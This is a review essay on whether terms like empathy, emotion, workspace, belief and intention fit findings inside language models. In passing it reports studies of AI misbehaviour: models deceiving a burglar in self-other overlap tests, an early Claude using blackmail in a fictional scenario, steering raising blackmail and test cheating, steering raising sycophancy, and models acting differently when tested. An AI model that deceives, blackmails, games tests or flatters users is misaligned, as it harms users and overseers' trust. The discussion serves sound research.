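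Most personas hardly moved the activations along the emotional-reactions direction, even when they changed the score considerably, whereas steering in Llama and Mistral changed both. So a model's replies can become colder without its activations moving far along the direction that is supposed to represent warmth. Ha and colleagues found that Llama's replies scored 0.105 lower for emotional reactions with the persona "black person" than with "person". Adding the direction raised both scores but didn't close the gap.

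Even one label in one model may not have a single direction. Jisun made a second Recognition direction in each model, using activations recorded while the model wrote replies instead of while it read them. The second direction was 78° to 83° from the first, so the two had little in common. All three of these studies used Qwen2.5-7B, which now has seven "empathy" directions that nobody seems to have compared across studies. The phrase "the empathy direction" is therefore misleading, and it would be more accurate to name the label, the model, the layer and how the researchers made the direction.

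*M-AIDE* (Mirnateghi, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) also automates the naming. Its system looks for features inside a model that processes therapy conversations, then classifies and explains them using psychological categories of empathy, without requiring people to inspect each one. The paper reports that distinct empathy features emerge in the deeper layers. Being able to name many features automatically doesn't make the names easier to justify. In therapy conversations, a feature that responds to the way therapists talk would be active in many of the same sentences as a feature that responds to empathy. Testing both on a warm letter from a friend and a therapist's note about appointment times would help to tell them apart.

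### Self-other overlap

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) starts from a theory about empathy instead of a set of labelled texts. In this theory, people empathise partly by using the same neural activity for other people's experiences as for their own. The paper cites studies in which unusually altruistic people showed more of this overlap in the anterior insula and people with psychopathic traits showed less, though the insula is also active in many other situations. For AI models, the paper uses "self-other overlap" to mean that a model has similar internal representations when reasoning about itself and about others.

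They wanted to make models more honest, and did not measure empathy. In their main test, a model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains something expensive, which both of them want to steal, and another contains something cheap. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the model deceives him if it recommends the room with the cheap one. For training, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. They then adjusted the model's weights to reduce the average squared difference between its activations on the two prompts at one layer:

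*L* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ for the self prompt − *a*ᵢ for the Bob prompt)²

The table shows how often the models deceived Bob. The last two columns give results for stories not used in training. Before training, all three models deceived him at least 98.8% of the time in these stories.

| Model | Before training | After training | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
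| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. In another version of the abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Mistral's rate of deception falls from 95.2% to 15.9%, so the initial rate differs between versions of the study.

The training clearly changed the models' answers in these stories, but there is a simpler explanation than empathy or honesty. A thief suggesting a room to itself will choose the one with the expensive object. If training makes the model process Bob's prompt in the same way, it will name that room to Bob too, which happens to be the honest answer. Critics of the method have made the related objection that a good assistant has to keep its own situation separate from the other person's. When someone wants a coffee, the assistant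 should bring it to that person and not to itself. A story in which Bob asks for the cheap object would help to test the simpler explanation, because a model that confused Bob's goal with its own would send him to the wrong room.

Carauleanu and colleagues anticipated that models might lose useful distinctions between themselves and others. They tested the models on a story in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks the object is. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered every question correctly, and CalmeRys answered 95.2% correctly, so the models hadn't completely lost the distinction between themselves and Bob. But the test only covers Bob's beliefs, so it doesn't directly address the coffee objection, which is about what he wants.

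It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from overlap. In Gemma, deception fell by about 91 percentage points, but when the researchers first measured the difference between the self and Bob prompts across all the MLP blocks, it hadn't changed on average. They then looked at the attention layers, where the difference had fallen from 11 to 7.7. Training another copy of the model to process prompts about Bob the same way as prompts about Alice would help show whether the self matters at all.

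In a second experiment, a simulated game, one agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a second agent followed the first. Carauleanu and colleagues rewarded the first agent for luring the second to the wrong landmark. After overlap training, the first agent behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. The average overlap also distinguished honest agents from deceptive ones almost perfectly.

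In this game, though, the network computed the "self" activations when the other agent was out of view and the "other" activations when that agent was in view. A network that completely ignored the other agent would therefore have perfect overlap. Such an agent wouldn't lure anyone into a trap, but that would be because it was indifferent to others, which is close to the opposite of empathy.

Another objection is that further training could remove the overlap. Suppose an agent learns from rewards and, because of the overlap, expects a reward of 2 when someone else is about to eat a cookie. It receives nothing, so it lowers its expectation, perhaps to 1 and then 0.5, until it no longer values other people's cookies. A defender of the approach replied that this doesn't fully happen in people, and that other incentives might preserve the overlap in AI systems too. Both the critic and the defender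 thought the human brain probably has mechanisms that protect the overlap, but nobody has shown how to build them into a model. The landmark experiment doesn't answer the objection, because the researchers kept training for overlap alongside the rewards until the end.

### Recognising, writing, helping and feeling

A nurse with an anxious patient may recognise the fear, say something kind, stay late to help, and feel anxious too. People call all of these empathy, but each can occur without the others, and the studies test some much more than others.

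The best evidence that models recognise distress comes from the sensitivity check in Jisun's experiment. All three models wrote warmer replies to emotional prompts than to neutral ones, by 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations on the classifier. The models must have distinguished the two kinds of prompt, but they may have done so by topic, which also differed. The result also doesn't show whether empathy directions help models recognise distress, because nobody tested whether removing one makes a model worse at working out what a person feels.

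Jisun and Ha and colleagues mostly tested whether models write warmly. In one of Jisun's examples, someone types that their sibling won't talk to them after an argument, and the model replies, "I can sense the pain in your voice," although it received only text. The reply may still comfort the person, but it isn't a reliable report of anything the model sensed.

Cadile's definition is about acting to help, but the steered models only wrote what they would do in a game. A stronger test would give a model a real task, let it use tools, and measure how much of the task it gives up when someone needs help. The stories about Bob tested a choice, but the honest choice helped a burglar, so they can't show whether a model cares about anyone.

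None of these studies tested whether a model feels anything. The labels used to make these directions describe only what a text says or the instructions its writer followed.

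## What do the terms "functional emotions" and "global workspace" claim about a model?

In 2026, Anthropic published two large studies that use psychological terms for what its researchers found inside its Claude models. In April, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions". In July, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reported a "global workspace" in the same model and some related models. The emotion study starts from examples labelled with words, much as the studies of empathy directions do, while the workspace study starts from a theory of human consciousness that makes several predictions.

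Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude because its weights aren't public. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people think about its models. These facts make outside checks more important than usual, but they don't make the results wrong.

### Vectors for 171 emotion words

Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". The model was told not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, thoughts or body language. The researchers then ran the stories through the model, averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, and subtracted the average over all the emotions.

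They also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues varied most. Each vector is named after the word in the instructions, and Sonnet both wrote the stories and supplied the activations. A vector therefore captures what Sonnet associates with a word, although the researchers checked a sample of the stories by hand.

On large collections of other documents, each emotion vector responded most strongly to passages that expressed its emotion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because decoding an emotion from stories that never name it requires little more than knowing which words tend to go with which emotions. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the procedure for 12 emotions, using new stories because Anthropic hadn't released the originals. It replaced the language model with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in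 every context. Averaging these lists over a story identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

The same objection applies to the arrangement of the vectors. Their two main axes correlated with human ratings of how pleasant (*r* = 0.81) and how intense (*r* = 0.66) the emotions are, but Sofroniew and colleagues expected simple word vectors to show a similar structure.

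Another of their tests is much harder to explain this way. They gave the model messages such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. Averaged word vectors would hardly change between these messages, and they also can't show what happens when researchers add an emotion vector to a model's activations.

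### Preferences and conduct

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities tended to rate higher when the "blissful" vector was more active while the model read about them (*r* = 0.71). For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74.

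They then steered the model while it read about half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity rated 212 points above another is preferred 77% of the time. Across the 35 vectors they tried, those that better predicted the model's preferences also tended to change them more (*r* = 0.85).

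This shows that the vectors can influence choices, but not that the model was in a blissful state when it chose. The researchers added the vector to the words describing an activity, so the model may have treated the activity as more blissful. Similarly, a brochure can persuade someone to choose a holiday without making them blissful while they read it.

Steering with the vectors also changed how the model behaved in tests that tempt it to misbehave. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs of one fictional scenario. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering away from it lowered it to zero. In programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. "Calm" had the opposite effect in both tests. But steering towards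 "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more likely to go along with users' mistaken beliefs.

These effects didn't depend only on whether an emotion was pleasant, since adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. In one example, steering with the "desperate" vector made the model cheat with no obvious sign of desperation in its text. Most of the experiments on empathy directions couldn't have detected such a change in behavior because they only scored the wording of replies.

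### Whose fear is it?

Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion", which the model produces using internal representations of emotion concepts. They explicitly do not claim that Claude feels anything or that the mechanism resembles the one in human brains. They also don't claim that emotions have a special status inside the model, which presumably represents hunger and soreness too.

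By this definition, a vector isn't an emotion by itself. The vector named "afraid" could represent any of these things:

- the concept of fear, which matters whenever a text mentions it
- the fear of a character in a story
- the user's fear
- a state that plays the role of fear in the model itself

Several experiments help separate these possibilities. When a user wrote that they felt or didn't feel an emotion, the early layers responded similarly to the emotion word either way. In later layers, the vector's activity fell almost to zero when the user said they didn't feel the emotion. So activity in the later layers doesn't just reflect that a text mentions the emotion.

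To separate the user's emotions from those in the reply, the researchers wrote eight messages, such as one from a user nervous about AI, that called for a reply in a different tone. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to their activity just before the reply (*r* = 0.11). The later activity better predicted the emotions in the reply (*r* = 0.87, versus 0.59 for the earlier activity). In another test, a user reported feeling great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a life-threatening dose. The "terrified" vector became active while the model was still reading the message, so it was not tracking how the user claimed to feel.

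The researchers also looked for vectors specific to Claude. They generated conversations in which a human and an AI assistant had randomly chosen emotions. The model represented the current speaker's emotion along one set of directions and the other speaker's emotion along a second set, nearly at right angles to the first. These directions were much the same for the human, the assistant, and characters called only "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the study found no vector for Claude's own fear as distinct from anyone else's.

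Finally, they looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotions, hid them or talked about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form that such a classifier can't detect.

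The vectors seem to represent whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write, which is different from being in an emotional state. A doctor who notes that a patient is terrified represents the terror without necessarily feeling it. If the doctor is terrified too, the terror affects the doctor's own decisions, perhaps including those about the next patient. Steering shows that Claude's vectors affect its decisions, so they do more than record an emotion. But the study found neither a vector reserved for Claude's own emotions nor an emotional state that persists.

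Sofroniew and colleagues reply to both points. Claude acts by writing the part of a character, the Assistant, so a representation of that character's desperation can change what the model does. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to a method actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. They also reply that persistent activity may be the wrong thing to look for, because a language model can look back at the earlier text at any point, while brains need ongoing activity to maintain a state.

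The second reply is reasonable, but a state that the model reconstructs when needed should still have lasting effects. If repeated failure at one task makes the model "desperate", the model should behave differently in an unrelated task later in the same conversation. Researchers could also interrupt a programming task to ask the model for a story about a desperate character. If the model then cheats more when it returns to the task, the character's desperation affects the system more generally. If it doesn't, the vector probably represents the emotions of characters, one of whom is the Assistant.

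### What emotion researchers and neuroscientists make of it

Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, compares Claude's functional emotions with emotions in animals, which reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. Goldenberg finds that Claude's representations change its output without this wider reorganisation. Speed is difficult to compare because a language model runs through the same layers for every token. However, researchers could measure whether steering towards "afraid" changes how long the model reasons before it acts, or which parts of a text its attention heads attend to. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, likewise concludes that the strongest evidence concerns "emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions".

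The neuroscientist Nicole Rust is more sympathetic to the term. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, she points out that people talk about a laptop's memory without supposing that the laptop experiences remembering. She would still prefer a different word for what Claude has, but finds few good alternatives. This usage works for memory because people agree that its function is to store information and retrieve it later, but researchers still dispute what emotions are for, as Rust herself notes.

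Rust also goes beyond the evidence in one example. When Claude had used up much of its computing budget, the "desperate" vector became active and the model wrote that it needed to be efficient. Rust takes this as the vector guiding the model towards a useful response. The researchers observed the vector here but didn't intervene on it, so it may have had no effect on the decision to be efficient.

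Rust hopes that studying Claude will help explain what emotions do in people. Stanford's Luo Lab, a neuroscience group, finds it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains. But it sees value in developing methods for analysing a complex system whose parts researchers can inspect.

### What a workspace should do

According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared, limited-capacity workspace that makes it available to many processors at once. A person can then report it, reason with it and use it for new purposes. The theory explains access to information. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether anything in Claude involves subjective experience.

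They searched for a workspace with a method they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final activations, at the same position or later in the text, averaged over 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), for positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h*(*t*) is the list of activations at position *t*. Multiplying *J* by the weights that the model uses to score a word gives a vector that shows which change in the activations would make the model more likely to use that word, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such vectors the J-space.

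For example, Sonnet answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In the middle layers, the lens detects "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" vector with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

They tested five predictions about what a workspace does and three about its structure, which are in the last three rows of the table:

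| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report the contents | Swap the item the model has chosen to name | The new item reached the top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part of the concept, and 5% with the rest |
| Instructions affect the contents | Ask the model to think of something while copying an unrelated sentence | The concept often appeared, but almost never without an instruction. Telling the model to ignore it didn't keep it out completely |
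| Reasoning uses the contents | Swap an unspoken step, such as "spider" | The answer changed as predicted in 70% of trials |
| Many processes can use the same content | Make the same swap in different kinds of question | 40% of swaps worked, or 53% at double strength |
| Automatic tasks don't need the contents | Swap "Spanish" for "French" for a Spanish text | The model named a French author instead of a Spanish one, but continued the text in Spanish |
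| The workspace occupies certain layers | Compare what the lens detects across layers | It ran from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model |
| Its capacity is limited | Count active vectors and test lists of words | About 25 vectors were active, and about six unrelated words stayed in the J-space |
| Other components broadcast its contents | Measure how strongly they respond | The next MLP block amplified the vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions |

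### How much do eight predictions support the name?

Some of the predictions are stronger evidence than others. The lens selects vectors for their effect on the model's words, so Gurnee and colleagues expected these vectors to affect its reports. Later layers must also pass that effect on, which probably explains part of the amplification.

The result for reasoning is more informative, because the method does not guarantee that the vectors a model uses to produce words also carry its unspoken reasoning. In a further test, the researchers located unspoken steps without the lens and split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The J-space part contained only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the other part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from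 re-entering the J-space.

The prediction about automatic tasks is harder to test fairly, because nobody has an independent list of which tasks are automatic for a language model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could count as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but under that definition the prediction can't fail. Answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU would count as automatic, for instance, because suppressing the J-space hardly affected performance on them, though few students would describe the task that way.

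In its summary of the workspace study, Anthropic writes that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" in the same experiments. The paper's results are more mixed. Suppressing the J-space severely damaged reasoning that took several unspoken steps, but the model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working.

Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found only some of the features that global workspace theory attributes to the brain. They haven't identified separate specialised processors, and information in a language model passes through the layers once per token instead of circulating in loops. The theory also predicts "ignition", in which one interpretation of an ambiguous input suddenly becomes dominant. To look for this, the researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in different proportions. Activations in early layers reflected the proportions,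 but from about the layer where the workspace begins, the activations represented one country or the other. The researchers consider it unclear whether this corresponds to ignition in the brain.

A sceptic could therefore describe the model more modestly, as storing intermediate results in a shared format close to words. Such a format would also help the model report its results, reason with them and use them for several purposes. The name "global workspace" adds a comparison with the brain, but there is least evidence for the features that would best distinguish a workspace from a shared format.

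Even so, researchers have run more tests that could have counted against the name "global workspace" than against the names of the emotion vectors. If the J-space had been necessary for every task, as many supposed theory-of-mind components seem to be, that would have conflicted with global workspace theory. By contrast, a vector for urgency could pass many of the tests for "desperate", since deadlines and failed attempts involve both urgency and desperation. The "desperate" vector also makes the model more likely to write "urgent" and "bankrupt". To separate the two, researchers could make a vector from stories about urgent situations without emotion, such as a computer scheduling jobs before a deadline, and test whether it increases cheating as much as the "desperate" vector does.

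The workspace study also relies on word labels, because the lens represents whatever it finds as single words. When the researchers told Sonnet not to think about something while it copied a sentence, "damn" appeared in the J-space in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before the model was trained as an assistant. They tentatively interpret this as a trace of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, but acknowledge they haven't shown that the word appeared because the model failed to suppress the thought. The eight predictions don't support this interpretation, because they concern the workspace as a whole and not the meaning of a particular word in it.

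Suppressing part of the J-space made Claude use more mechanical language to describe both its own experience and how someone felt on opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to help the model write about experience in general, whether or not the model has any.

### Outside checks

Anthropic asked several experts to comment on the workspace study. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they included Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the version of the theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache explain that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June, and that the study was still changing, partly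 in response to their questions. Their questions probably improved the study, but they were therefore commenting on work they had influenced. They also did not repeat the experiments independently.

Outsiders can try the method because the Jacobian lens works on models with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one such model, but one example can't test the eight predictions. *J-Space* also concludes that the study doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

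Sofroniew and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues, who had found directions for several emotions in other models and used them to change how often those models refused requests. Tigges and colleagues had found similar directions for positive and negative sentiment. These studies make it more likely that emotion directions are common in language models, but neither group tested whether a "desperate" vector leads other models to cheat or blackmail.

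## Can psychological terms apply to the inner states of a network at all?

Even if every result described so far were correct and had been replicated by other laboratories, philosophers would still disagree about whether anything in a network deserves a name such as "belief" or "intention", because they disagree about what beliefs and intentions are. The same probing result can be strong evidence on one view of the mind and almost irrelevant on another. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes about language models to such disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

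### Mental states as internal states

On a representationalist view, a mental state is an internal state that has content and plays the right causal role. Someone believes that it is raining if a state inside them represents that it is raining and combines with their other states in the usual way, so that a wish to stay dry leads them to take an umbrella. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes. The proposition is what the state represents, here that it is raining, and the attitude is the person's relation to it, such as believing, wanting or fearing it.

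Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to look for propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, in AI systems. Finding concepts isn't enough, because a model whose concepts of killing and of humans are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, because we would expect very different behaviour depending on whether the model believes it, has it as a goal, or supposes it for the sake of argument.

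Some labels don't show that the model has the concept they name. Chalmers discusses a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet and labelled "sycophancy". It is active when the model is being sycophantic, but people can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the label may describe a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than a concept the model represents. The same doubt applies to directions labelled "empathy".

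Chalmers notes that most theories of how an internal state gets its content appeal to information, use or both. According to an information principle, a state represents cats if it correlates with cats under suitable conditions, while according to a use principle, it represents cats if it leads to processing and behaviour directed at cats. Probes provide evidence of information, and interventions provide evidence of use. So if representationalists are right, these methods test for some of what makes a state a belief.

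A standard example is a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) reports that probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the activations for a black square to those for a white one, the model's moves better suited the altered board.

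Representationalists also have a reason not to rely on behaviour alone. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies to each remark by looking up what comes next. It would converse as well as a person, but few people would say it understood anything. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many conversations to store, but the argument only requires that such a machine is possible in principle. Alex Grzankowski argues similarly about language models: intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, so researchers have to look inside.

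Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from different theories of representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from a selective process such as evolution or training. They argue that language models meet all five, but also point out that beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they may have such dispositions, but the evidence is inconclusive. So even if representationalists are right, a good probe and a good intervention together support only part of the claim that a model believes something.

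### Does Mistral believe that Noor has almond milk?

Several philosophers have proposed conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a representation. Jacqueline Harding proposes three for a model's representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them for its task, and it must be possible for them to be wrong. The last condition excludes mere traces, such as tree rings. People can miscount the rings, but the rings themselves can't be wrong about the tree's age in the way a map can be wrong about a road.

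Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for belief, which a representation can meet to different degrees:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it gives the same verdict when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, gives opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation, and also works for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
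- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it works out what to write.

They argue that accuracy or coherence alone is too weak, as the failure of earlier truth probes on negated sentences showed.

Zhu and colleagues' probes for what is true in a story are a good test case, because the researchers treated the decoded information as Mistral-7B's own belief. The probes do well on accuracy, with the best reaching 97.8% on stories like the one about Noor. Coherence is largely untested, because the stories came with plain statements and not with negations or combinations of them. The evidence for uniformity is encouraging, since largely the same attention heads did well on another collection of stories. But if the best probe's direction were how Mistral stores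 its beliefs, it should also separate true statements about capital cities from false ones.

Subtracting the direction for what is true in the story made Mistral less inclined to answer with the real contents of the pitcher, which is some evidence that the model uses this information. A stronger test would be whether the information also affects other decisions. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was apparently using that representation as a belief. Researchers could tell Mistral that a customer has a nut allergy, push its representation of "the pitcher contains almond milk" towards "false", and see whether it offers the customer the milk.

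Harding's condition about error suggests another test, using the statements that the best probe got wrong, about one in 45. If Mistral also gives wrong answers about what is really in the pitcher in those stories, its representation was probably wrong. If it answers correctly, either the probe misread the representation or the model relied on something else.

### Belief and acceptance

Even if Mistral passed all these tests, "belief" might be the wrong word for what the probes found. Someone who reads about Noor treats it as settled that her pitcher contains almond milk, but doesn't believe the pitcher exists. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "acceptance" to mean treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it.

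A café owner, for example, may believe that a cake almost certainly contains no nuts but still treat it as if it does when a customer with a severe allergy asks. Her belief depends on evidence, such as the recipe, but what she accepts also depends on the stakes, so she may treat the same cake as nut-free when the next customer merely dislikes nuts.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probing techniques are too coarse to separate belief from acceptance. People act on the claims they accept, accept claims on many subjects, and have to keep those claims fairly consistent. The claims they accept are often true as well. A representation could therefore do well on the conditions for belief even if the model accepts its content without believing it.

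This is a good objection to existing datasets but a weaker one to probes in general. Researchers could write some pairs of prompts about the cake in which only the evidence changes, and others in which only the stakes change. If a model's position along the supposed belief direction shifted with the recipe but not with the customer's allergy, that would favour interpreting the direction as belief. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself, and nobody seems to have done it.

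They also worry that researchers find the concepts they already have in mind. In the Othello model, classifying the squares by colour gives very different results from classifying them by whether they are held by the player whose turn it is. A researcher who thought only about colours could easily have misjudged what the model represents.

### Can a model intend a rhyme?

The philosopher Iwan Williams compared two kinds of internal state in language models with Bratman's account of intention. The evidence that these states met the account's conditions was much stronger for some conditions than for others.

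*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one candidate, the function vector. When a prompt contains a few examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, big: small" for giving opposites, a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which is the function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations for a text without examples can make the model do the task.

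The other candidate is a feature that directly affects how likely the model is to write particular words. In Anthropic's experiments with rhyming couplets, features for a possible rhyme became active before Claude had written the line that would end with it. Friedman and Duede report Williams's assessment as follows:

| Condition for an intention | Do the candidates meet it? |
|---|---|
| Its function is to make the world match its content | Plausibly |
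| It can concern outcomes that are some way off | To a small extent, since it can concern words at least ten tokens ahead |
| Its content can be abstract, so that there are many ways to fulfil it | Yes |
| It involves commitment, so it is stable and resists reconsideration | Doubtful |
| It belongs to a system of plans that constrain one another | Only partly |

It is doubtful that the model commits to one word, because the alternatives still influence what it writes. A model that has apparently settled on "hat" for its rhyme may write a line that would also suit "cat", and the representation of "cat" affects how it writes the line. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from human ones. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B. Someone who chooses a picnic spot near a museum in case it rains still intends to have the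 picnic.

Newer results affect other rows of the table. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. If "give the opposite" has a different vector in each format, function vectors are less abstract than they appeared. But they also found other vectors, likewise made from the outputs of attention heads, that changed less between formats.

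In *What's the Plan?*, Maar et al. (2026) steered models at the end of one line of verse and changed both the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words leading up to it. This worked even in models with a billion parameters. The result is good evidence that a representation formed early can shape a whole line, but it doesn't show that the model commits to a rhyme. Researchers could test for commitment by measuring whether changing the rhyme takes stronger steering once the model has begun the line.

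If representationalists are right, Williams's approach is a good way to use internal evidence, because it allows that evidence to count against applying a psychological term as well as for it. It also lets researchers say that a state resembles an intention in some respects without claiming that the model intends anything.

### Patterns in behaviour

Friedman and Duede would instead have researchers start by observing what models do across many kinds of conversation, varying the instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier text. One of their examples is a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and observed whether the models chose single-use or reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about the subject, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted significantly. Friedman and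 Duede point out that we can learn this, and take it into account when we use models, without deciding whether models have beliefs.

They draw on a similar argument about neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Another example concerns fish that locate objects by producing electric fields. Scientists had studied the fish's responses to signals that covered the whole body. They did not realise that prey produce narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. They then applied these narrower signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

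If this view is right, a probing result is a poor place to start but can still help explain behaviour that researchers have already described. The studies of false beliefs give the view some support, because OLMo 2 13B's answers depended so much on the wording that a probe tested on only one version of the passages would have been misleading.

But behaviour has limits as evidence too. Economists can find out what people think is likely by offering them bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model can't receive the winnings and may not care about money. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them. And when Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with the "desperate" vector, a reader couldn't always have told from the text alone why it cheated.

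Daniel Dennett gives behaviour a more fundamental role. He holds that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In one example, a programmer says of a rival's chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This description is a good guide to the program's moves, although no line of its code contains such a rule and the tendency results from many parts working together. Dennett counts the remark as true because it describes a real pattern in the moves.

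Failing to find a "queen out early" component in the chess program would not refute the remark. Likewise, if Dennett is right, failing to find a belief component in a language model wouldn't show that the model has no beliefs, and finding one wouldn't by itself settle that it has any. Internal evidence would still help researchers judge how far a pattern extends. If they learn that a model answers belief questions by copying the only colour in the text, they can predict that it will fail when the text mentions two.

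Chalmers prefers an approach that David Lewis set out in 1974. Lewis imagined that we knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl and had to work out from them what he believed, wanted and meant. This could only be a thought experiment with people, but researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a network whose weights they can access.

### The dog's snout

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are even more sceptical about internal evidence, although they are unusually willing to attribute minds to language models, which makes them inflationists in the terms of *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and conclude that it has beliefs, desires and goals. They argue that internal findings are neither necessary nor sufficient to show how it thinks.

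Cappelen and Dever argue that reasoning doesn't require internal states that correspond to its steps, because whether someone is following a rule may depend partly on facts outside the person's head. On this view, a model could reason from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" to "the match is off", even if a researcher found no such states inside it.

The argument that internal findings aren't sufficient starts with a network that recognises animals in photographs. Researchers find a unit and generate the image that activates it most. The image looks like a dog's snout, so they conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by detecting snouts. But the image is just an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers supplied the description "snout". In another example, a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina becomes active whenever someone thinks about Aristotle, but it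 doesn't follow that the person is thinking about Argentina.

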